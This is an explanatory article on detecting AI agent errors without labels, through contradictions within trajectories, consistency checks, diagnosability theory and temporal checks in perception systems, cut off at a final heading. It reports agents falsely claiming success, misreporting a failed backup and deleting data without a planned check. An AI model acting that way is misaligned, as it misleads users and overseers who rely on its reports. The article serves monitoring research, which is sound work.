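# Detecting AI agent errors without labels, through contradictions across long trajectories

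## The problem: finding an agent's mistakes without an answer key

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database, and uses the results to choose its next step. A second program, called the harness or scaffold, passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, counts the model and harness together as the agent. It defines the trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of the world after the attempt. For example, a booking agent can end its trajectory by announcing that it has booked a flight even though the database holds no reservation.

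In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the trajectory as an alternating sequence x_0, a_0, o_1, x_1, …, o_T, x_T, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action, and o is the observation that follows it. The log contains the actions and observations but only part of the states. Wang and colleagues also borrow three terms from older work on dependable computing: a fault is a possible cause of trouble, an error is a deviation in the state, and a failure is a violation of the task's requirements.

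One of their cases, a run of 201 logged events in a simulated software company, shows how the three connect. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations along the way showed signs of the mix-up, but the agent didn't act on either.

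A monitor, a program or model that reads the trajectory and raises alarms, might have caught this by comparing one moment of the run with another. Such comparisons are useful because they don't need an outside source of truth, which isn't available for most agents in daily use.

### Why the right answers are missing

Some tasks can be checked automatically. Code, for example, can be compiled and tested. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports interviews with 20 deployment teams and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed systems, conducted between April and November 2025. Most of the agents had no fast automatic signal of correctness, though coding was an exception. The mistakes of an AI agent used in insurance came to light only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or held-up patient approvals. Of the 31 practitioners who described their evaluation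 methods, 74% relied on people to check the output. This was workable partly because the runs were short, with 68% of the deployed agents taking at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

Human review becomes harder as agent runs get longer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that agents produce intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that users who face repeated approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Researchers face the same problem. For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to annotate 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. They judged purely manual annotation prohibitively expensive, so they had a language model draft the annotations for people to correct.

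Careful readers also disagree about where the errors are. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students in computer science read failed runs that averaged 156 steps and marked the step that introduced the decisive error. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gave its annotators a stricter rule, which was to mark a step wrong only if it had an explicit trigger, such as a contradicted observation or an inconsistent claim. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement, between 0.78 and 0.94 on a similar scale, but their annotators started from a machine-written draft, which may have made their answers more alike.

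Some work is also too difficult for the reviewer to judge, even with plenty of time. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of work will defeat human oversight long before its difficulty does. Their evidence includes a remark by the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Whether there is too much work to review or the work is too difficult, a monitor faces much the same problem, because nobody supplies the right answer.

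### What label-free means

A label is a judgment about a whole run or a single step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. They judge only the agent's thought and action, not the environment's response, and call the earliest incorrect step the first mistake. A label-free monitor has only the trajectory, without any such labels, when it looks for errors.

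That still allows labels elsewhere, and they are hard to do without. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a detector that uses no labeled failures. It records the model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network) at each step, measures how far they lie from the average over earlier successful runs, and scores the whole run by its most unusual step. The alarm threshold is set at the level that would flag 10% of those same successful runs. Someone therefore still had to identify which earlier runs had succeeded, and in the main test only 64 of 660 had.

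A detector trained on labeled failures can need more labels when the tasks change. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) trained simple text classifiers to spot customer-service agents that wrongly announced success. The classifiers lost much of their accuracy when moved from airline tasks to retail tasks or vice versa, and Advani needed 50 to 100 labeled runs of each class to recover most of it.

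Evaluating a detector that runs without labels still requires some labels. Nobody can tell how many failures it misses, or how many of its alarms are wrong, without checking at least a sample of runs for actual mistakes.

### A migration that goes wrong

In the invented run below, an agent has to move a company's records from an old database table to a new one and then delete the old table.

| Step | What happens |
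|---|---|
| 6 | The backup tool returns an error: the backup failed. |
| 7 | The agent notes "backup complete". |
| 31 | The agent plans to compare the row counts of the two tables before deleting the old one. |
| 45 | The agent reports less free disk space than before. The figure is correct. |
| 58 | The agent deletes the old table without comparing the row counts. |
| Throughout | The agent assumes that the timestamps are in UTC, the international time standard. They are not, and nothing in the run contradicts the assumption. |
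| Final report | The agent states that the backup is in place. |

The clearest conflict is between steps 6 and 7, where the agent's claim contradicts its own observation. A reader can spot it without an answer key and with very little knowledge of databases. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of conflict external inconsistency. It uses the term internal inconsistency for a conflict between two things the agent itself holds true, such as a robot's records listing a microwave as both open and closed.

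No two of the agent's claims in the migration run really contradict each other. Its note about the backup at step 7 agrees with its final report, so a monitor that compared only the agent's own statements would find nothing wrong there. The monitor might well flag the disk space, because the figure at step 45 differs from the earlier one. But both figures were right when the agent gave them, because copying the records used up space in between.

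The deletion at step 58 conflicts with the plan at step 31 to compare the tables first. A plan is neither true nor false, so the deletion does not refute it, and agents sometimes drop a plan for good reason (a legitimate revision). If the agent had no such reason, it skipped a safeguard by deleting the old table without checking that the new one was complete. The new table may still be complete, so the inconsistency does not prove that data was lost.

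The agent's final report to its user can be compared with the record of the run. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent reports success on a task it failed, and found it in 36% of 1,730 failed customer-service runs. Advani identified these cases using a benchmark score that compares the final database with the correct one. A monitor in deployment often cannot make that comparison. In the migration run, the log is enough because it still contains the error message from step 6.

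Nothing similar helps with the timestamps in the migration run. The agent begins with a wrong assumption, reasons from it correctly, and never observes anything that contradicts it. This is a self-consistent error, and such errors also occur in real runs. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without any message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23. Until then, a monitor looking for contradictions would have had little evidence of the mistake.

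How much this approach can achieve depends on how often real failures resemble step 7 rather than the timestamps. In one set of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that contrary evidence was already present in 72%.

The migration run also doesn't include an action that conflicts with the task instructions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, sorts unfaithful actions by whether they contradict the observations, the history of the run, or the task instructions. If the user had forbidden any deletion, step 58 would belong to the last group, and a monitor could recognize that only if it could read the instructions.

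### What the agent ought to believe

Behind these comparisons stands an idea of what the agent should have believed at each step. The theory of decision-making under incomplete information has an exact form for it, the belief state:

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here s_t is the true state of the world at step t, h_t is the history of actions and observations up to then, and b_t(s) is the probability, given h_t, that the world is in state s. Luo and colleagues take the definition from Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). In the standard theory, the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing the next action. The theory also gives a rule for updating the belief state after each new action and observation.

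Suppose that before step 6 the agent should give the backup a 0.95 probability of succeeding. After the error message, the probability that a usable backup exists should fall to about 0.02, but the agent writes its note at step 7 as if it were 1. With the timestamps, nothing in the history distinguishes UTC from another time zone, so a careful agent might assign 0.7 to UTC and 0.3 to the alternatives, and keep those probabilities. The actual agent acts as if UTC were certain. It is surer than the evidence allows, but comparing any two log entries wouldn't reveal this.

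Language-model agents do not normally write such probabilities down, so a monitor has to infer what the agent takes to be true from its claims, answers and actions, which are only partial evidence.

### Comparing several runs instead

The comparisons so far are all within one run. Another label-free method is to run the same task several times, or ask several models the same question, and treat disagreement as a sign of a possible error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests this with several models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family was as useful a check as a much stronger model, but the stronger model was more useful on open-ended factual questions.

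Running the migration five times could expose the time zone error, which no comparison within a single run can reveal. If the agent looked up the time zone in only one run, that run would disagree with the other four. If the agent assumed UTC in all five, the runs would agree and all be wrong. Repetition could also mislead. If the backup tool failed in the first run but worked in the second, the agent's reports about the backup would differ even though both were true.

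Agents' results also normally vary from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A company that wants an old database table deleted also wants it done only once, so repeating the task would require a copy of the whole system.

### Scoring a detector

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 50 fail, so the base rate of failure is 5%. A monitor raises an alarm on 30 of those 50, so its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 60%. It also raises an alarm on 95 of the 950 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 10%. Of its 125 alarms, 30 are correct, so its precision is 24%.

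The same monitor would have much higher precision if failures were common. With 500 failures among the 1,000 runs, it would raise 300 correct alarms and 50 false ones, for a precision of 86%. Published precision figures also depend on how many of the tested runs failed. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the start of coding runs and predict whether each run was already doomed. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but half of the runs in the test had failed. Recall was 18.2% when the model had only the name of the task and 28.8% when it also had the requirements, so it missed most of the doomed runs.

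Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the usual summary of these scores is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks 80% of such pairs correctly, and one with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than chance. Because AUROC always compares one run from each group, it does not depend on the base rate of failures, so a detector with a good AUROC can still have poor precision when failures are rare.

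Naagarajan and Streif's detector scored 0.787 on customer-service tasks. A judge, meaning a language model asked to decide a question about a trajectory, labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and even its finer-grained probabilities scored only 0.433. Step count alone scored 0.716. A contradiction detector has to beat that score before anyone can credit its performance to the contradictions.

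## What a contradiction proves, and what it cannot

Suppose an agent states at one step that a file exists and at a later step that it does not, and nothing in between could have deleted the file. At least one of the two claims is wrong, and we can know this without checking the file.

A contradiction alone doesn't show which claim is wrong. If the claims are yes/no, exactly one is wrong, but if more values are possible, both can be. An agent that reports 4,100 rows in a table and later 4,200 may have miscounted twice. A contradiction also doesn't show that anything is still wrong. If the second claim corrects the first, the monitor has found a mistake that the agent already fixed.

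Agreement proves even less than contradiction does. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates this with two experts who take the same test. If they disagree on any question, at least one of them has made an error, but if they agree on every question, they could both have any score from zero to perfect. The same holds when one agent answers the same questions at two different times.

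### What a disagreement rate reveals about errors

Take N yes/no questions about facts that did not change during a run, and suppose the agent answered each one twice, at different steps. A share d of the pairs disagree. Each disagreeing pair contains exactly one wrong answer, because the two answers are opposites. Each agreeing pair contains either no wrong answers or two. The 2N answers therefore include at least dN wrong ones and at most dN + 2(1 − d)N. Dividing by 2N gives bounds on the average error rate e:

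d/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − d/2

With 100 questions and d = 12%, the 12 disagreeing pairs contain 12 wrong answers, and the 88 agreeing pairs contain between 0 and 176. The total is between 12 and 188 out of 200, so the error rate is between 6% and 94%.

The lower bound is the useful one because it lets a company that tolerates at most 5% wrong claims reject this agent without checking any answers. The upper bound excludes very little, and a longer run doesn't narrow the range, because the gap between the bounds is 1 − d however many pairs there are. The gap is widest for an agent that never contradicts itself, whose error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the questions have more than two possible answers, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound rises to 100% because both answers in a disagreeing pair can be wrong.

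Corrada-Emmanuel gets similar limits by counting. When a grader sorts ten items into two groups, there are 286 possible combinations of the true group sizes and the number of correct answers in each group. Knowing that the grader put four items in the first group and six in the second reduces the possibilities to 35, which still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

Counting how often two graders give each verdict can justify an alarm. In one test, GPT-4 and a panel of people compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 called three pairs ties, and the panel called ten. No answer key would let both graders score above about 46% on every type of verdict, so a user who required 50% on each type would know that at least one grader fell short. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel points out that such alarms have no false positives. But they don't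 identify the grader at fault, and they can understate the problem. When other human experts' verdicts served as the answer key, GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties.

### Consistency checks for models that people cannot grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) extended the idea from repeated questions to any questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. It proposed the method for models whose answers people cannot grade, either because the model is better than any person or because nobody knows the answer yet. Software testers had already been checking relations between a program's outputs since at least 1998, under the name metamorphic testing. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) had also used logical constraints, such as categories that exclude each other, to estimate classifiers' error rates without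 labels.

Fluri and colleagues write a consistency rule as

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x. P is a relation between the inputs that people can verify, and Q is a relation that the true outputs must satisfy whenever P holds. For example, a team's chance of surviving the group stage of a World Cup cannot be lower than its chance of winning the tournament. If the model's outputs violate Q while P holds, at least one of them is wrong.

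In the migration run, x₁ and x₂ can both be the question of whether the backup exists, asked at two different steps. P then holds only if nothing happened to the backup between those steps. P does not hold for the two disk-space figures, so they do not break a rule of this kind.

Chess was the natural first test because chess programs already play far better than people. The main program, Leela Chess Zero, rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its rating should stay the same if White and Black swap places, if a player makes the only legal move, or if a board without pawns is rotated or reflected. Across 400,000 positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases when the sides were swapped and in 6.3% when a forced move was played. Rotating or reflecting the board changed it by that much in 20.2% of 200,000 positions without pawns. Changes above 0.5 were much rarer,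 occurring in only 0.09% of the positions without pawns. But in one position from a master-level game, playing Leela's recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%.

Increasing search eightfold reduced the number of failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. A monitor that only reads a finished trajectory cannot search this way, so it can detect only the conflicts that happen to arise.

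For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested two then-current OpenAI models on 380 questions about future events. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | What must hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question leaves the probability unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
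| Monotonicity | Some quantities move only one way, such as the 100-meter world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chance of A given B fits with the chance of B given A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers asked the same question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrasing violations.

The legal tests produced fewer conflicts. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. That low rate doesn't show that the other decisions were right, because the model had only a few facts about each suspect, and a simple but bad rule is easy to apply consistently. In a separate test on human rights cases, rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed a classifier's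 verdict, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its findings of no violation.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether consistent models are also more accurate. It measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts, and compared this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. On questions from prediction markets, forecasters that did worse on a conditional-probability check also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. The negation check gave a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. Part of the relationship may arise because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

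Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to fit a chosen consistency check. It improved on that check, but its results on other checks and its accuracy, measured by Brier score, did not reliably improve. They note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrasing checks. A low contradiction rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for an agent whose developers have trained or prompted it to avoid contradictions. They also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028, which will allow a longer test of whether consistency predicts accuracy.

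### Finding the wrong claim

Locating the error behind a conflict takes more comparisons than detecting the conflict. Computer engineers worked out how many in the 1960s. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) considered a machine whose units test one another. In their diagnostic graph, each unit is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first unit tests the second. Each test gives a result of pass or fail. A sound unit always gives the correct result, but a faulty unit may give either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. The full set of results is called the syndrome, and the task is to identify the faulty units from it.

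A system is t-diagnosable if, whenever no more than t units are faulty, the syndrome identifies all the faulty ones. This requires at least 2t + 1 units. For example, suppose that up to two of four units may be faulty, and that the units are split into two pairs. If each unit passes its partner and fails both members of the other pair, either pair could be the faulty one, and the syndrome doesn't show which. The same can happen in any system with 2t or fewer units, because the units can be split into two groups of at most t.

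If at most t of n units are faulty, n ≥ 2t + 1, and every unit tests every other, the faulty units can always be identified. Preparata and colleagues prove this using loops in which each unit passes the next. If one unit in such a loop is faulty, the unit that passed it must be faulty too, and so on around the loop, so the units are either all sound or all faulty. As before, agreement alone doesn't show which. But the units in a loop of more than t can't all be faulty, so they must all be sound. Agreement can therefore prove that units are sound, but only if a limit on the number of faults has been established some other way.

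The number of units isn't enough by itself. Suppose five units stand in a ring, and unit 1 tests unit 2, unit 2 tests unit 3, and so on until unit 5 tests unit 1. If only unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 fails it, and units 2, 3 and 4 pass their neighbors. Unit 1 may pass or fail unit 2. Either way, unit 5's fail result follows three passes in a row, which identifies unit 1 as the faulty unit.

Suppose units 1 and 2 are both faulty. Unit 5 still fails unit 1, but unit 1 wrongly passes unit 2, and unit 2 passes unit 3. The syndrome is one fail and four passes, which could also appear if only unit 1 were faulty. The ring is therefore 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable, even though five units satisfy n ≥ 2t + 1 for t = 2. Identifying t faults also requires at least t testers for each unit, and each unit in the ring has only one. The tests can still identify at least one of two faulty units, so a technician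 could replace it and run the tests again.

Repeated yes/no claims about one fact are a simple version of the same problem. If at most t of 2t + 1 claims are wrong, the majority answer is right, but a majority vote is reliable only when that assumption holds.

The number of faults that can be identified also depends on how reliable the tests are. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) analyzes 18 tests that compare the outputs of a self-driving car's obstacle detectors. If a test always fails when something it covers is faulty, the system is 5-diagnosable, meaning that all faults can be identified as long as there are no more than five. That number drops to three if a test can pass when everything it covers is faulty, and to zero if a test can pass whatever faults are present. A language-model judge that sometimes overlooks contradictions is at best as reliable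 as the tests in this last case. Its results may still be good evidence, but they can't guarantee that faults will be identified, so a monitor would have to treat them as probabilities.

### Linking one moment to the next

Diagnostic graphs describe a system at a single moment. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) extended them to cover multiple moments. Their example is software that works out a self-driving car's position from GPS, a map, cameras and other sensors. Its modules can test one another. For instance, if the GPS places the car in a lake, the map module can mark the GPS as failing the test.

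The example has 11 modules, enough for five faults by the formula n ≥ 2t + 1, but it is only 1-diagnosable. Besides having enough nodes and enough testers for each node, a t-diagnosable graph must have enough tests between different groups of nodes. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, every group of n − 2t + p nodes must test more than p nodes outside the group. The example is not 2-diagnosable because, with t = 2 and p = 1, every group of eight modules must test at least two others, and one group of eight tests only one.

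Antonante and colleagues then took the three modules that produce output 100 times a second. At any single instant, these form a 1-diagnosable graph. Over 0.02 seconds they produce three sets of outputs, which gives nine nodes. Because a car's position cannot jump from one hundredth of a second to the next, the researchers could add tests comparing outputs across time. With tests between outputs one and two instants apart, the graph became 3-diagnosable. An updated version, also called *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), appeared that November and was last revised in October 2021.

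The rise from one to three is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because each module at each instant counts as a separate node. A module that stays faulty for all three instants therefore counts as three faults and uses up the whole allowance. The separate graphs could already identify that module, since each contained only one fault. The links make it possible to handle several modules failing at the same instant, as long as they are sound before or after, but do little for faults that last. In the simulated drives of the 2022 study, linking two instants raised the best method's overall accuracy at identifying faults only from 93.30% to 93.60%.

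### Claims that share a source

An agent's false beliefs often last. If the agent in the migration run carries its false belief about the backup through three steps, that counts as three faults. Suppose that after its note at step 7 it restates "backup complete" ten more times before its final report. Excluding the report, the run then contains 11 wrong claims and one correct error message. Even ideal tests can identify at most five faults among twelve nodes, and a majority vote would accept the agent's claim by 11 to 1.

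The theorem still holds when faults have a common cause, because it covers every pattern of up to t faults. But a common cause removes the reason to believe that there are no more than t. Consider nine claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than three are wrong is about 0.06%. If eight of the claims copy the first, that chance is 5%.

Independence would also make the disagreement rate more informative. If the errors in the two answers to each question are independent and equally common, the disagreement rate d and the error rate e are related by d = 2e(1 − e). For d = 12%, this gives an error rate of either 6.4% or 93.6%, instead of anything from 6% to 94%. If the agent is known to be usually right, the error rate must be 6.4%. But if the errors have a correlation of ρ, which cannot be calculated from the disagreement rate alone,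 the formula becomes d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the same 12% disagreement means that 40% of the answers are wrong.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

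How often two models make the same error varies from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models' repeated answers to difficult science questions. When at least one answer in a pairing was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer 2.1% of the time for one pair of models and 46.5% for another.

These figures compare separate models, so they don't measure how closely one agent's claims depend on each other within a run. That dependence is probably stronger, because the agent can normally read its earlier notes when it writes later ones. For example, it can repeat "backup complete" without checking the backup again.

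The error message at step 6 is stronger evidence than all ten restatements because it depends on what happened to the backup. It lowers the probability of a usable backup from 0.95 to 0.02, which shifts the odds from 19 to 1 in favor to 49 to 1 against, a factor of 931. A message that appears after 93.1% of failed backups and 0.1% of successful ones would have that effect.

The ten restatements don't change the odds. The agent learned nothing more about the backup after step 6, so it was equally likely to repeat the note whether or not a usable backup existed. The probability therefore stays at 0.02. A monitor that treated the restatements as ten independent reports, each right 80% of the time, would multiply the odds by 4 ten times and calculate a probability above 99.99% that the backup was there.

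A monitor can avoid this mistake by tracing each claim to its original observation and counting claims that share one only once. The migration run then has two nodes, the error message and the agent's belief. Two nodes can reveal a conflict but not locate the error, since n ≥ 2t + 1 gives t = 0 when n = 2.

Knowledge about the sources can help show which side of a contradiction is wrong. Here the agent's note is based only on the message it contradicts, so the note is more likely to be wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone tested a simple version of this approach in their driving simulations. Marking the less reliable module in each conflict as faulty gave 92.39% accuracy, compared with 84.85% for marking both.

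Another way to break the tie is to make a second observation. If the agent lists the backup folder and finds no file, two observations contradict one belief, and three nodes are enough to identify one fault. The second observation must not be prone to the same errors as the first, though. Asking the same backup tool for its status could repeat the same bug, just as two image classifiers trained on similar data can pass a test that compares them because they make the same mistake. A folder listing avoids that problem, but it shows only whether a file exists. Restoring a few records would be a better test because it would show whether the backup can be used.

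## Temporal consistency checks in machine perception

A self-driving car's camera, recording 30 frames a second, films the vehicle ahead again after about 0.03 seconds. The vehicle can't disappear or turn into a bicycle in that time. If the car's software detects the vehicle in one frame, misses it in the next and detects it again in the one after, the software has almost certainly made a mistake. A check for this pattern can find such mistakes without labeled video.

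The software is usually an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and gives the box a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. Many detectors process each frame separately, so a slight change in light or sensor noise can change the result. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) shows a detector that finds a man and misses a woman in one frame, then does the reverse 0.03 seconds later.

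They also measured how often this happens. Of the objects present in two neighboring frames, they counted the share that a detector found in both or missed in both. This consistency score ranged from 83.2% to 97.1% across several widely used detectors and videos. At 83.2%, the result changed for 16.8% of the objects, so by the bounds in the previous section the miss rate was between 8.4% and 91.6%. A detector that finds nothing scores 100%. Computing the score requires human labels showing where each object is, so it can be used to test detectors but not to monitor them without labels.

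### Model assertions

A label-free check has to work from the detector's output alone. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, introduced a simple way to write such checks. A model assertion is a short function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score when an error seems likely. For checks over time, a developer supplies three things:

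1. An identity function, which gives each output an identifier. For traffic video, it gives every new box a number and keeps that number as the box moves from frame to frame.
2. An attributes function, which lists the properties that must match whenever the identifier is the same. A vehicle's class is one, since a car should remain a car.
3. A time threshold T, the shortest period for which an object can plausibly appear or disappear.

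The researchers' software then generates checks that, by default, allow each identifier at most one transition, from present to absent or the reverse, in any T-second period. Suppose T is one second and the detector loses a car for 0.2 seconds before finding it again. That makes two transitions within a second, so the check raises an alarm. A car that drives out of view and stays away makes only one transition and raises no alarm.

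The right value of T depends on the application. Kang and colleagues also tested a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis, so the researchers set T to 30 seconds. The check is triggered when the model's prediction switches from one rhythm to another and back within that time.

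To measure precision, they drew 50 random alarms from each check and inspected them by hand.

| Check | What triggers it | Alarms with an error in the model's output | Alarms with an error in the output or the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV news | A face changes identity, gender or hair color within a scene | 100% | 100% |
| Heart rhythm | The diagnosis switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% | 100% |
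| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes briefly | 96% | 100% |
| Appear | A vehicle shows up only briefly | 88% | 100% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% | Not applicable |
| Agree | Camera and laser-scanner detections don't match | 98% | Not applicable |

The multibox and agree checks compare outputs from the same moment, so they don't test consistency over time. Six of the appear check's 50 alarms came from errors in the identity function alone. The detector's boxes were correct, but the function failed to recognize two of them as the same vehicle.

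These figures are high, but they don't measure recall, because the researchers inspected only cases that had already been flagged. A vehicle that the detector never finds can't flicker, so a check for flickering would miss it. The TV footage also came from segments already known to be problematic, which makes high precision easier to reach.

The assertions found errors that would be missed by a more common kind of monitor, which flags outputs when the model's confidence is low. Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors that each video check had found, and some ranked around the 94th percentile of confidence among all boxes. A missing box has no confidence score, so for flicker they averaged the scores of the boxes around the gap.

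The software can also propose corrections. It replaces a mismatched attribute with the most common value for that identifier, and it fills a gap by adding a box, which a developer-written rule places based on the neighboring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained a vehicle detector on 1,000 frames of street video corrected this way, with no human labels. Of these frames, 750 had triggered the flicker check. On video from a different day, the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, rose from 34.4 to 49.9.

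It's unclear how much of the detector's gain came from the corrections. The original detector was trained on still photographs, and the retrained one was also trained on 1,000 frames from the street in question, which may have helped even without corrections. The researchers didn't compare it with a detector retrained on uncorrected output. The heart-rhythm model improved much less, from 70.7% to 72.1% accuracy.

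### Inferring errors from neighboring frames

Filling every short gap in the detections assumes that the detector was right before and after the gap. In *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos*, Zolfaghari Bengar, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019) instead weighed the evidence from several frames at once to choose which frames people should label, on the theory that a detector learns most from the frames it gets wrong.

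Their method follows each detection up to three frames forward and backward, using an estimate of how the pixels move. If the detection lands on another detection of the same class, the method links the two. If it lands where the detector found nothing, that spot becomes a candidate for a missed object. The method then labels every detection as real or false, and every candidate as a missed object or empty space, so as to minimize this cost:

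cost = (detections labeled false) + (candidates labeled missed objects) + (links whose two ends disagree about whether an object is there)

In a five-frame example, the method follows each detection for two frames in either direction. If the detector finds a car in frames 1, 2, 4 and 5, all four detections lead to the same empty spot in frame 3. Accepting the detections and treating the spot as empty carries a penalty of 4, one for each broken link. Treating all four detections as false also carries a penalty of 4. Treating the spot as a missed car carries a penalty of only 1, so the method chooses that explanation.

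The same method applies in the reverse case, where the detector finds a car only in frame 3. The explanation with the lowest penalty is one false detection, which has a penalty of 1. But if the detector labels a shadow as a pedestrian in all five frames, accepting every detection carries no penalty, so the method does not flag the repeated error.

The evidence that these inferences are correct is indirect. Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues show examples of errors the method found but report no precision or recall. Instead, they measure how well a detector performed after people had labeled the frames the method chose. On synthetic driving videos, with 12% of the frames labeled, the detector's mAP was 0.599 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing frames by their true number of false detections gave 0.607, and choosing them at random, while avoiding near-duplicates, gave 0.578. Zolfaghari Bengar and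 colleagues take the small gap between 0.599 and 0.607 as a sign that the error estimates are good, but choosing frames by the detector's own uncertainty came nearly as close, at 0.597. The method led more clearly on real videos, with 0.830 against 0.821 for the best alternatives.

### Rules in temporal logic

Some engineers want to state exactly what a perception system must do and have a program check it as the system runs. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements, with operators such as "always", "until" and "in the previous frame". Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a monitor for a version of this language that can also refer to objects, their classes and the areas of their boxes. A simplified form of one of their rules is:

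for every object i in the current frame: (confidence(i) > 0.8 and i is away from the image edges) ⇒ i was in the previous frame with confidence > 0.7

Any object that the detector reports confidently, and that isn't near the edge of the picture, must also have been there in the previous frame. The edge condition prevents false alarms when objects enter or leave the camera's view. Another rule requires an object's box to share at least 30% of its area with its box in the previous frame, because a real object can't move that far between frames.

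The rule starts from objects in the current frame and checks earlier frames, so it flags a car's disappearance only when the car reappears. That might be too late for emergency braking.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor in a driving simulator, with scenes such as a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They report only how long the checks take, which was under a millisecond per frame with ten objects in view, and did not test whether the alarms were correct.

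### The Kalman innovation test

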